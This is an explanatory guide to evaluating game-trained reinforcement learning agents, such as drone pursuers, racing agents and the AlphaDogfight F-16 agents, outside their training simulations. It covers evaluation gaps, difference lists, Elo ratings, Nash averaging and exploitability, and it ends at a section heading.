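# Testing game-trained AI agents for use outside their training game

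## What game-trained agents are and what a game score leaves out

A game-trained agent is an AI system that learned how to act against opponents mainly by playing a game or a simulation, often millions of times. The training game is everything that stayed fixed while the agent learned: the rules, the physics, what the agent could observe and do, the opponents it met and how it scored points. The best-known agents play board games and video games, and several have beaten the strongest human players. Engineers also build game-trained agents for work outside the game. An agent's intended use is the real task, place, opponents and limits for which a tester is judging it.

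The intended uses include air combat, car and drone racing, attacking and defending computer networks, and advising on wargame plans and security patrols. In air combat, a game-trained agent beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights at the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) studied the most ambitious of these uses, advising military commanders who run large operations, in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a study for the research institute RAND. They wrote that the success of such systems against world experts in strategy games raises the question of whether they could also outdo people in this role, but that the risks are unclear. They recommended starting with small, narrow problems.

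General language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned most of what they do from text. They belong to this subject only where game-like tasks formed or tested the behaviour in question. Two papers are borderline cases. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a general model for images and text, one version of which learned only from game data, and tests the model in games it had not seen. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) presents a test, COA-Bench, that trains no agent. It scores simple generators of military plans in a small artificial setting and was designed to allow language models to take the same test later.

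### How engineers make such an agent

For example, in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) built a simulated game in which three drones carrying nets try to catch a fourth drone. They have ten seconds to do it, inside a box of air 32 metres long, 32 wide and 16 high. The practical aim is to remove intruding drones from protected airspace.

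At every time step, each drone receives an observation consisting of its own velocity, orientation, altitude and distance from the walls, and the position and velocity of every other drone relative to itself. The drone responds with an action, which here means a total thrust for the rotors and a rate of turn about each axis. The policy is the learned rule that turns the observation into the action, and in this game it is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given what the agent observes, so a policy need not be deterministic.

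The reward is a number the game assigns during play. Every pursuer earns 10 points for a catch. A drone that crashes or leaves the box loses 30 points, and a collision between two pursuers carries a 10-point penalty. At each step, the pursuers lose 0.04 points and the evader gains the same amount.

Reinforcement learning turns these rewards into a policy. The current policy plays many rounds while the computer records each observation, action and reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more total reward more likely, and the cycle repeats with the new policy. Gavin and Bronz trained both sides this way, without anyone programming an interception manoeuvre. They ran 1,024 copies of the game at once on a single desktop machine. Each side played 5 billion steps, and training took about five and a half hours.

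The pursuers need somebody to chase, and self-play supplies that opponent. The agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself or, in an asymmetric game like this one, against a rival that is also learning. One side freezes its policy while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of agents for the strategy game StarCraft II, points out that once the program has picked an opponent, the learner can treat that opponent as part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

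In plain self-play, the learner fits itself to the latest opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones. It can cycle through strategies A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The usual remedy is to keep a pool of frozen past opponents. Gavin and Bronz had each side play half its rounds against the newest opponent and half against the pool, drawing harder opponents more often. A past opponent against which the learner scores x, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets a weight of (1 − x)². An old evader against which the pursuers score 0.2 has a weight of 0.64, so it is drawn 64 times as often as one against which they score 0.9, which has a weight of 0.01.

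In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained their agent AlphaStar in a pool they called a league. The league also included "exploiters", agents that trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. It produced almost 900 distinct players over 44 days.

### A score belongs to one game and one set of opponents

Zhang and colleagues state the goal of the learning agent as the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Writing out what that expectation depends on gives the quantity that a tester needs:

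J(policy; game, opponents) = the expected score of the policy when it plays this game against these opponents.

"Game" means everything in the training game except the opponents, including the starting positions and the scoring rule. "Opponents" means a list of policies and how often each one appears. The score may be the training reward or something easier to interpret, such as the share of rounds won.

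The drone chase shows how much the last term matters. Gavin and Bronz trained pursuers in several ways and ran 10,000 rounds for each pairing of pursuers and evader. These are some of the catch rates, in per cent:

| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained on scripted pursuers | Evader from plain self-play | Evader trained on a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted evader only | 65.2 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
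| The latest rival only | 69.3 | 62.5 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| A pool of past rivals | 88.1 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

Across the top row, the catch rate falls from 65.2% to 3.5% even though the policy, physics and arena stay the same. In the pairing with the 3.5% catch rate, the pursuers crashed in 84.3% of all rounds while trying to follow an evader more agile than the one they had trained on, so most of the lost rounds were crashes rather than escapes. The bottom row looks far steadier but, like the top row, it covers only opponents that Gavin and Bronz made themselves.

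A claim that an agent is "superhuman" is a statement about J with all three terms fixed. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) defines the word precisely, as a faster lap than the fastest human player's in each scenario. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) claims superhuman performance in time trials with no other cars on the road, and each of its policies worked for one combination of track and car.

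OpenAI Five, which defeated professional players at the team game Dota 2, had a base pool of 17 of the game's characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the inability to play all of them among the agent's main limitations, and *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that some rules were simplified, with certain items banned. AlphaStar relied on fewer such simplifications. DeepMind (2019), which built it, reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server, using the same maps and conditions as humans. This strong result still covers only one game and the people playing it at the time.

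The evaluation gap is the change in J when the game and the opponents change from those of training to those of the intended use:

gap = J(policy; training game, training opponents) − J(policy; intended use, real opponents).

A tester can measure how much each term contributes to the gap by keeping the policy frozen and changing one term at a time. For the pursuers in the top row of the table, changing the opponent alone accounts for a drop of 61.7 percentage points. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the game changes. Four of five training runs for one network-attack agent reached a win rate of 95%. On a network layout absent from training, the final policy averaged 65.53%, with a standard deviation of 4.77 points over 100 random seeds. The study presents this as evidence that the policy generalises reliably. The small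 spread shows that the result is repeatable, but the win rate still fell by roughly thirty points when the agent moved to another simulated network.

The subtraction only makes sense if both sides use the same measure of success, and the choice of measure affects the result. The pool-trained pursuers did worst against an evader with a cruder control system (left out of the table above), catching it in 76.9% of rounds. That evader crashed on its own in another 14.3% of rounds, which the catch rate counts as failures for the pursuers. Counting those rounds as successes raises the figure to 91.2%. Whether a crashed intruder should count as a success depends on what it lands on, which the simulator doesn't model.

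### Why training favours whatever stays constant

Training compares policies only by their scores in the training game. Suppose two pursuit policies catch the evader equally often, but one needs to know the evader's position to the centimetre while the other would tolerate an error of a metre. Both get the same score. If the first caught the evader slightly more often, training would favour it, because the simulator always supplies the exact position. Training also favours policies that exploit any other regularity that raises the score, whether or not that regularity exists outside the game.

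Gavin and Bronz saw this happen with the walls of their arena. The evader learned that pursuers avoided the boundary, so it flew along the walls. They added a penalty to keep the evader in a smaller volume in the centre. The pursuers then learned to push it against the edge of that volume and wait, since it would avoid crossing. The penalty stopped the evader from exploiting the walls, but it let the pursuers exploit a limit that a real intruder would not have.

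Of the conditions a game holds fixed, access to information is often the most favorable to the agent. In a game of perfect information, such as Go, both players see the whole state of play. The drone chase is not a perfect-information game, because all players move at once, but its policies still receive the exact position and velocity of every drone. Gavin and Bronz call this a strong assumption and leave detection and tracking for later work.

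Timing is part of the game too. Vinyals and colleagues added delays to AlphaStar's play and capped its rate of action, reasoning that StarCraft was designed with human limits in mind and that removing them changes the nature of the game. An agent trained on data that always arrives instantly has had no practice handling data that arrives late.

A game score can also leave out how well an agent recovers from a crash, because the game restarts. In the drone chase, the round after a crash begins with four intact drones. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) took a policy from the simulator to a real track, where the drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The humans could hit something at full speed and carry on if their drone still flew, but Swift had not been trained to recover.

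Swift's reward also left out the opponent. It gave points only for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift always flew for the fastest time. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this may make it take too much risk when ahead. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions.

One remedy is to vary during training whatever will vary in use. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that this has to include both the surroundings and the other players, since agents overfit to fixed environments and other players change their behaviour in response to the agent's. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that policies overfit to the other agents in training. The table above suggests that a varied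 pool helps a good deal, though it can only help with the things developers thought to vary.

### Three questions to keep apart

A tester who asks whether an agent is good may want to know how well it does on average, how badly a determined opponent can beat it, or whether it behaves acceptably while winning. Testers often use one headline score to answer all three questions.

The average is J itself, taken over a realistic mix of opponents. The answer to the second question is the lowest J that any single opponent can force on the same policy in the same game. A policy can have a higher average than another but a lower worst case, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the usual opponents play scissors 80% of the time and paper 20%, always playing rock averages +0.6 and random play averages 0. An opponent who has studied both players will beat rock every time,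 for a score of −1, but can do no better than break even on average against random play.

Game theorists call the amount that such an opponent can gain exploitability, and researchers have used trained opponents to beat Go programs of superhuman strength. AlphaStar earned its rank under an anonymous account against whomever the server supplied, and Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. Outside the game, opponents such as an air force or a criminal group would have strong reasons to play repeatedly.

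Acceptable behaviour needs its own measure. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) states the task as "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", so winning is only part of it. Designers usually try to cover the rest by adding penalties to the reward, but an agent can still gain from bad behaviour if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

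In the drone chase, a catch earns 10 points and a crash loses 30. Ignoring the smaller terms, a dive that ends in a crash with probability p and in a catch otherwise has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p, which is positive whenever p is below one in four. If the alternative is to earn nothing, training will favour a dive that wrecks the drone one time in five. The best pursuers took much less risk than that, but 7.7% of their rounds against the strongest evader still ended with a pursuer crashing. That may be acceptable for an 88.4% catch rate over open water, but probably not over a full stadium, and J would be the same in both places.

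## Listing the differences between the training game and the intended use

A tester can't judge the result of a trial without knowing exactly what the agent is for, so a test programme begins with a written claim that names the task, the conditions, the opponents and how much failure the user will tolerate. Official requirements may set some of these in advance. The tester then records every known difference between the training game and the intended use in a difference list, with a test for each.

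Air combat is a good example of the method. The best-known contest between a game-trained agent and a fighter pilot had many unrealistic features, and the people involved have publicly described most of them.

### How the AlphaDogfight Trials worked

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether AI systems could learn to dogfight. In a dogfight, a pilot manoeuvres behind or across an enemy aircraft at close range to hit it with a gun. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives APL's account.

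Eight teams entered, including small companies, a university research institute and Lockheed Martin. Their agents flew a model of the F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. APL wrote a set of opponents of increasing difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, and "Rosie" made small, timed changes of altitude and speed. "BUD FSM" chose scripted responses based on the state of the fight, and "AlphaMav0" learned by self-play. The teams received these opponents before the first event to train against, so a good score against them partly reflected performance against opponents available in training.

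At the first trial, in late 2019, the agents struggled even to fly the aircraft. By the finals in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, had trained for about five weeks, through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. It beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4, then fought a human pilot, call sign "Banger", who had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. They fought five times from neutral starts, which give neither side an advantage. DARPA (2020) announced that the agent had won all five fights, and Banger never scored a hit.

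*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2023) reports that the Lockheed Martin agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. Two agents of clearly unequal strength therefore got the same perfect score against a human expert, which suggests that the conditions they shared strongly influenced the result.

### Writing a claim that a trial could refute

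In the final match, Heron's agent beat one pilot in a virtual-reality headset in all five simulated fights. The agent had exact knowledge of both aircraft and used a simplified gun. Some people drew much larger conclusions. Javorsek (2021), the Air Force colonel who managed the programme for DARPA, called it "not debatable" in his slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an opponent who has it. He did not specify the aircraft, sensors or rate of failure, so it is hard to think of a result that would count against his claim.

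If the intended use is live practice dogfights, which DARPA's wider programme was working towards, a testable claim might be that the agent wins at least 60% of its fights against instructor pilots who have studied its earlier fights, and comes within 500 feet of their aircraft in fewer than one fight in 1,000. The claim would cover guns-only practice fights between two F-16s, by day, in clear weather and above 5,000 feet, with the agent using only its own aircraft's sensors.

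The figures of 60% and one in 1,000 are invented for the example. A real user has to set their own before the trials, because afterwards it is easy to decide that whatever the agent achieved was good enough.

### Seven headings for the comparison

*Dynamics* covers how the aircraft and its surroundings respond to the agent's actions. The Trials used an unclassified F-16 model, which will only approximate real aircraft.

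*Observations* are everything the policy receives. Pope and colleagues list the agent's position, motion, fuel and control surfaces, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, all without sensor noise.

*Actions and delay* covers what the agent can command, how often, and how late the effect arrives. Heron's agent issued about ten commands a second, according to its lead developer, Ben Bell, which is far slower than the adjustments "on a nanosecond level" that Banger described to FlightGlobal. Many of its competitors seemed to issue fifty. Heron's agent had an advantage in timing because its information was never late.

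The weapon is another difference. Each aircraft had an invisible cone extending from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its nose and one degree to either side. An opponent inside the cone at a distance of d feet lost health at a rate of (3,000 − d)/2,500 per second, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. The agent didn't need a trigger, and Bell admitted that the cone spared Heron from teaching it when to fire. At 2,000 feet, one degree is only about 35 feet, so the game heavily rewarded very precise aiming.

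*Opponents and partners* covers who else is acting, what they can see and whether they learn. *Rules and norms* covers what people in the intended use avoid doing even though it is physically possible.

*Objective* means the difference between what the game scores and what the user wants. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Bell said the agent would enter a neutral pass if it estimated a 51% chance of a kill. In a practice fight, losing is harmless but a collision destroys two aircraft, so an instructor would decline many passes that the agent would accept.

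Finally, *length and restart* covers when a round ends and what carries over to the next. A fight in the Trials ended after 300 seconds or when either aircraft ran out of health, so the winner never had to fly home. An aircraft that sank below 1,000 feet lost all its health.

### The list for the Trials

Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* contains the fullest set of caveats, and most of the rows below are based on it. A difference flatters the agent if it makes the agent score higher in the game than it would in use, and handicaps the agent if it makes the agent score lower. The figures of 60% and one in 1,000 come from the example claim.

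| Heading | Trials compared with live practice | Likely effect and direction | Test that isolates it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Exact data on both aircraft; real sensors make errors and lose track | Flatters: aim gets worse with error | Add realistic sensor error to the opponent's state, and change nothing else | Wins 60% |
| Actions | A damaging cone; a real gun has a trigger, limited rounds and shells that take time to arrive | Flatters: pointing is easier than shooting | Replace the cone with a model of the gun | Wins 60% |
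| Rules | No minimum separation; 500 feet in practice | Flatters: close passes win fights | Record the closest approach in every fight | Under 500 feet in fewer than 1 fight in 1,000 |
| Rules | No limit on gunshot angle; 135 degrees in practice | Flatters: head-on shots count | Ignore damage from shots beyond the limit | Wins 60% without them |
| Opponents | The pilot feels no g-forces | Handicaps: the pilot can turn hard without tiring | Hold the opponent to turns that a pilot can sustain | Win rate does not fall |
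| Opponents | One against one; other aircraft can stray into a practice area | Flatters: the agent never meets a third aircraft | Fly a third aircraft through the fight | Breaks off every time |
| Opponents | The agent could not learn during the event, but the pilot could | Handicaps in the event; flatters compared with months of use | Same pilots, 50 fights over several weeks, with recordings to study | Wins 60% of the last 20 |
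| Dynamics | Open-source F-16 model | Unknown | Vary drag, weight and engine response within plausible limits | Wins 60% at every setting |
| Objective | Rewards a slightly better than even gamble | Flatters: the score ignores collision risk | Start fights in which only a close pass offers a quick shot | Declines the pass every time |
| Length and restart | The fight stops at the kill | Flatters: nothing afterwards counts | Run the simulator for one more minute | Stays 500 feet clear and above 5,000 feet |

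The separation and angle limits come from real rules. The US Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules, sets a minimum distance of 500 feet between most aircraft in air-to-air practice. Within 9,000 feet of the target, pilots must stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees off its tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. For unlimited manoeuvring, the floor is 5,000 feet above the ground, five times as high as the one in the Trials.

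Javorsek told FlightGlobal that the agents broke the separation and angle limits "routinely", and that DARPA wanted this because it let the agents explore tactics that the Air Force considers too risky to practise. The limits don't apply in combat, but Banger pointed out that pilots form habits by following them, and that the agent exploited his reluctance to fly at another aircraft or take a head-on shot. The missing rules therefore inflated the agent's results in two ways, since the agent could use its best tactic and its opponent had been trained to avoid that tactic.

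Pilots also have a combat reason to keep their distance. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and noted that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. A game that ends when the enemy is destroyed can't penalize the agent for hitting the debris.

It is unclear how much the g-force difference matters. Bell noted that the headset put Banger at a disadvantage, but that the absence of g-forces may have helped him, since he pulled several 9g turns in the last fight. The simulator held both aircraft to the same g limit. Javorsek added that in combat an aircraft's weapons and fuel tanks limit its turns more than the pilot does. If he is right, a loaded F-16 could not make those turns with either a human or an AI flying it, and the g-force difference matters less than the online arguments about the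 match suggest.

The evidence on the row about learning is mixed. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and had five fights, about ten minutes in all, to work out how to beat Heron's agent. In the last one, he avoided the early head-on passes and dragged the fight down towards the minimum altitude. This was shrewd, because earlier versions of the agent had hit that floor in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had fixed the weakness by then, and Banger still lost, but he lasted longer than before. Pilots who practised against the same frozen agent every week would have far more time to find something better.

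### The case for starting with a closed problem

DARPA defends its choice of an unrealistic problem as deliberate. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible, told Aviation Week that dogfighting is "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well", and that machines were still a long way from making the intuitive decisions needed in battle management. Pope and colleagues add that human pilots must master these basic manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions. APL concluded that the best agents could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information".

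This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, because if the agents had failed with perfect information and a simplified gun, there would have been little point in trying them with worse sensors. Javorsek's slides describe a series of increasingly realistic trials, starting in simulation and moving to small drones, a jet trainer and then an F-16. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that developers later flew an agent on a modified F-16.

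But the defence doesn't cover everything DARPA officials said. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agency's acting deputy director declared in the speech opening the competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. A win in a closed problem is a reason to run the next test, but it can't replace that test.

### Deciding which rows to test first

Most programmes cannot test ten rows thoroughly, so the tester needs to rank them. A simple method is to score each row from 1 to 3 for consequence and for uncertainty, then multiply the two scores to get its priority. The consequence score reflects how much harm would follow, or how badly the claim would fail, if the difference worsened the agent's performance. The uncertainty score reflects how much informed people could disagree about the size of the effect.

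Perfect knowledge of the opponent scores 3 for consequence, because the agent's whole style depends on precise aim, and 3 for uncertainty, because the Trials contain no fights with realistic sensors. Its priority is 9, so it goes first. The frozen agent might score 2 and 3, for a priority of 6. The missing g-forces score 1 and 2, for a priority of 2, since the error probably works against the agent.

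Multiplying consequence by uncertainty can give a misleading priority, as the separation rule shows. The rule scores 3 for consequence but only 1 for uncertainty, because the agents are already known to have broken it. The low priority means that a test would reveal little. The developer still has to retrain the agent or block its close passes. The row then needs a new score, because nobody knows how well the altered agent would fight.

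Air Force rules require everyone to stop manoeuvring if an unscheduled flight endangers the mission, but the observations in the Trials have no entry for a third aircraft, so the agent can't react to one. Before this was worth testing, the agent would need observations that include other aircraft, or an outside system to order it to stop.

### Changing one thing at a time

The basic test freezes the policy, repeats the same starting positions and changes one row of the list at a time. Any consistent change in the score is then due to that row. Ten rows require eleven sets of fights, one for each row and one with nothing changed.

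In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) separately varied delays, noise and other real-world difficulties in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot walk. Performance fell as they delayed observations or actions by up to 20 time steps, whereas delaying the reward did no significant damage until the delay reached about 100 steps. A tester who listed the difference only as "delay" would miss this contrast.

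But the combined effect of two differences isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an agent points perfectly at a target 2,000 feet away, where the edge of the cone is 35 feet from its centre. A sensor error of 20 feet leaves the target inside the cone. So does a delay of a tenth of a second if the target is crossing at 200 feet per second, since it moves only 20 feet. If both errors are in the same direction, the aim is off by 40 feet and the agent misses.

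For any two differences, the interaction is

J(both) − J(first only) − J(second only) + J(neither),

where J is the score, as before. If an agent wins 90% of its fights with neither difference, 85% with the first, 84% with the second and 40% with both, the interaction is −39 percentage points. Adding the separate losses would have predicted 79%. Effects can also overlap. An agent that wins mainly by head-on shots may lose the same victories to a ban on those shots as to noisy sensors, so the combined loss is smaller than the sum.

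Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that leading learning algorithms failed quickly when several of the difficulties they studied were combined, even though each was mild. Their agents trained under these disturbances, while a tester usually disturbs a policy that has finished training, so the result applies only loosely to such tests. A finished policy would probably cope worse, if anything, because it has had no chance to adapt.

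Testing every combination of ten differences would take 1,024 sets of fights, and testing just the pairs would add 45 sets to the original eleven. A plan that needs fewer fights is to test each difference alone and then all ten together. If the combined score is much lower than expected from the separate results, the tester removes one difference at a time from the full set to see which removals raise the score most, then examines those differences in pairs.

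### What nobody thought to write down

Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin found a difference that almost no list would have included. When they moved their agent to a computer with a different type of graphics processor and replayed identical scenarios, some wins became losses. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these small errors built up until the simulated aircraft flew a noticeably different path. The team suspected, but did not confirm, that the processors rounded numbers differently. They retrained the policies with the observations cut to six decimal places and the actions to two.

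The physics, opponents and rules had all stayed the same, so a comparison under the seven headings could easily have found no differences. The team found the problem because they repeated a test that should have given the same result and didn't. This check is worth doing deliberately, by running the unchanged game on the equipment the agent will use in service before changing anything else.

It also helps to show the list to people from different trades. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that a real dogfight can begin in any direction and at any altitude, and that the hardest part is perceiving what the adversary is doing. A programmer whose simulator supplies the starting position and the opponent's exact state might not think to list either as a difference. Even after such a review, the list will include only differences that someone has thought of, so testers also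 subject the agent to changes its developers did not foresee.

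## Measuring how strong the agent is within its game

Testers need to know how strong the agent is in the original game before they change anything. Otherwise, they will struggle to tell whether a poor result comes from the change or from a weakness the agent already had.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest measure is the share of games won against a given set of opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games on the public ladder, but 70% against players rated 100 or more. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 (74%) and 32 to 18 (64%).

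A win rate against weak opponents is almost useless as a measure of an agent's strength. Ataraxos, an agent for the board game Stratego, won nearly every game against a standard set of bots, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) concludes that this benchmark is useful only as a sanity check.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, try to correct for the strength of the opposition. Each player i has a rating r, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

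P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

In the Elo system, a player's predicted chance of winning is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 76% with a lead of 200 points and 91% with a lead of 400. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so a rating of 2,000 is meaningful only relative to the ratings of other players in the pool.

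### Strength that runs in a circle

Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, the three pure strategies get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of them, even though one always beats the other.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues analysed such a cycle, which earlier research had found among real Go programs. They fitted Elo ratings to seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The cycle consisted of Zen and two AlphaGo versions, one using a network that judges positions (the "value" version) and the other using a network that proposes moves (the "policy" version).

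| Pairing | Elo prediction | Actual win rate | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 41% | 70% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 42% | 60% | 55% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension of Elo that gives each program two extra numbers to describe cyclic strengths.

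A tester can check whether a single rating would mislead before computing one. Under Elo, odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B in 70% of games and B beats C in 70%, A's odds of beating C should be 7/3 × 7/3, which is a win rate of about 84%. If the measured win rate is far from that, a single rating will mislead, and the tester should report the win rates for every pairing.

### Copies of a weak opponent

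The choice of opponents can also distort a rating when there is no cycle. Suppose agents A and B break even against each other, but A beats a beginner in 99% of games and B beats the same beginner in 90%. If every pair plays equally often, A's Elo rating is 28 points higher than B's. Adding nine more copies of the beginner to the pool widens the gap to 164 points, which implies that A will beat B 72% of the time, even though they still break even.

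Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove this effect. It works in four steps:

1. Convert each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match and 4.6 for a 99% win rate.
2. Set up a second game, in which two players each pick an agent, or a mixture of agents, and score the log-odds of their pick beating the other's.
3. Find the mixture that no other pick beats on average. If there are several, take the most evenly spread.
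4. Score every agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the example, the mixture is half A and half B. The beginner gets no weight because picking it only leads to losses. A and B therefore both score 0, no matter how many copies of the beginner are in the pool.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle of three agents in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The plain average of each agent's log-odds of winning is 0. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15, although neither agent has changed. Nash averaging gives a third of the weight to A, a third to B and a sixth to each copy of C, so every score stays at 0.

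They also applied the method to published results for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place. They suggest that agents had looked better than humans on average because the collection contained too many games that suit agents.

Nash averaging can ignore opponents that matter for the tester's intended use. It gives the beginner no weight even if nine out of ten real opponents are beginners. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly criticizes the method because it may judge agents on only a few of the available tasks and doesn't let users mark some tasks as more important. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), for example, only three of ten candidate teams received any weight. If the tester knows roughly which opponents the agent will meet, the average score J over that mix is the better measure.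 Nash averaging is more useful when nobody knows the mix.

A rating measures an agent only against the opponents in the pool. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but are easy for other opponents to beat.

### What a perfect opponent could win

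Exploitability removes the dependence on a pool by considering every possible opponent. The standard definition applies to two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value v, the average score a player gets when both sides play perfectly. For a fixed policy,

exploitability(policy) = v − the lowest J that any opponent can force on the policy.

The opponent who forces that lowest score is playing a best response. If a policy's exploitability is zero, no opponent can push the policy's score below the value of the game. When both players' policies have zero exploitability, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

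Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper wins against rock (½), draws against paper (¼) and loses to scissors (¼), for an average of ½ − ¼ = 0.25 points a round. The opponent would average 0 by always playing rock and −0.25 by always playing scissors, so paper is the best response. The value of the game is 0, so the player's policy has an exploitability of 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, and a player who chooses evenly at random has an exploitability of 0.

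Many games treat the two seats differently, so researchers usually take a policy for each seat and average:

exploitability(pair) = ½ × (best response's score against the first policy + best response's score against the second).

The value of the game cancels out of this sum, so evaluators don't need to know it. Some publications report the full sum, called NashConv, instead of half of it, so the same agent looks twice as exploitable.

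Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) show in *Approximate Exploitability* how far this measure can differ from head-to-head results. They trained a standard learning agent on Leduc, a miniature form of poker. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 for random play. Yet a nearly perfect Leduc player won only 0.72 per game against it, about 30% of what a best response would have won. A nearly perfect player guards against losses but doesn't try to exploit an opponent's mistakes, just as random play, the perfect strategy in rock-paper-scissors, only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

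Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also recording how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

### Lower bounds for large games

Computing an exact best response means working through every situation in the game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which fixes the bet sizes and has about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version, in which players can bet any number of chips, has about 10^160.

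For games of this size, researchers build an opponent to exploit the policy and measure how much it wins. A perfect opponent would win at least as much, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. A high result proves that the policy is weak, but a low one may only mean that the researchers didn't find a strong enough opponent.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a method of this kind that takes little computation. It needs access to the program's policy, which gives the probability that the program takes each action with each possible hand. The method starts by treating all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales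 the results to add up to 1.

To choose its own action, it looks one move ahead and assumes that nobody bets again afterwards. If there is nothing to call, a bet of a chips is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a],

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the chance of beating it if it doesn't. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and local best response has a 40% chance of winning at the showdown. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold half the time, and the chance of winning against the remaining hands is 30%, betting is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips, so it bets.

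### What the method found in winning poker programs

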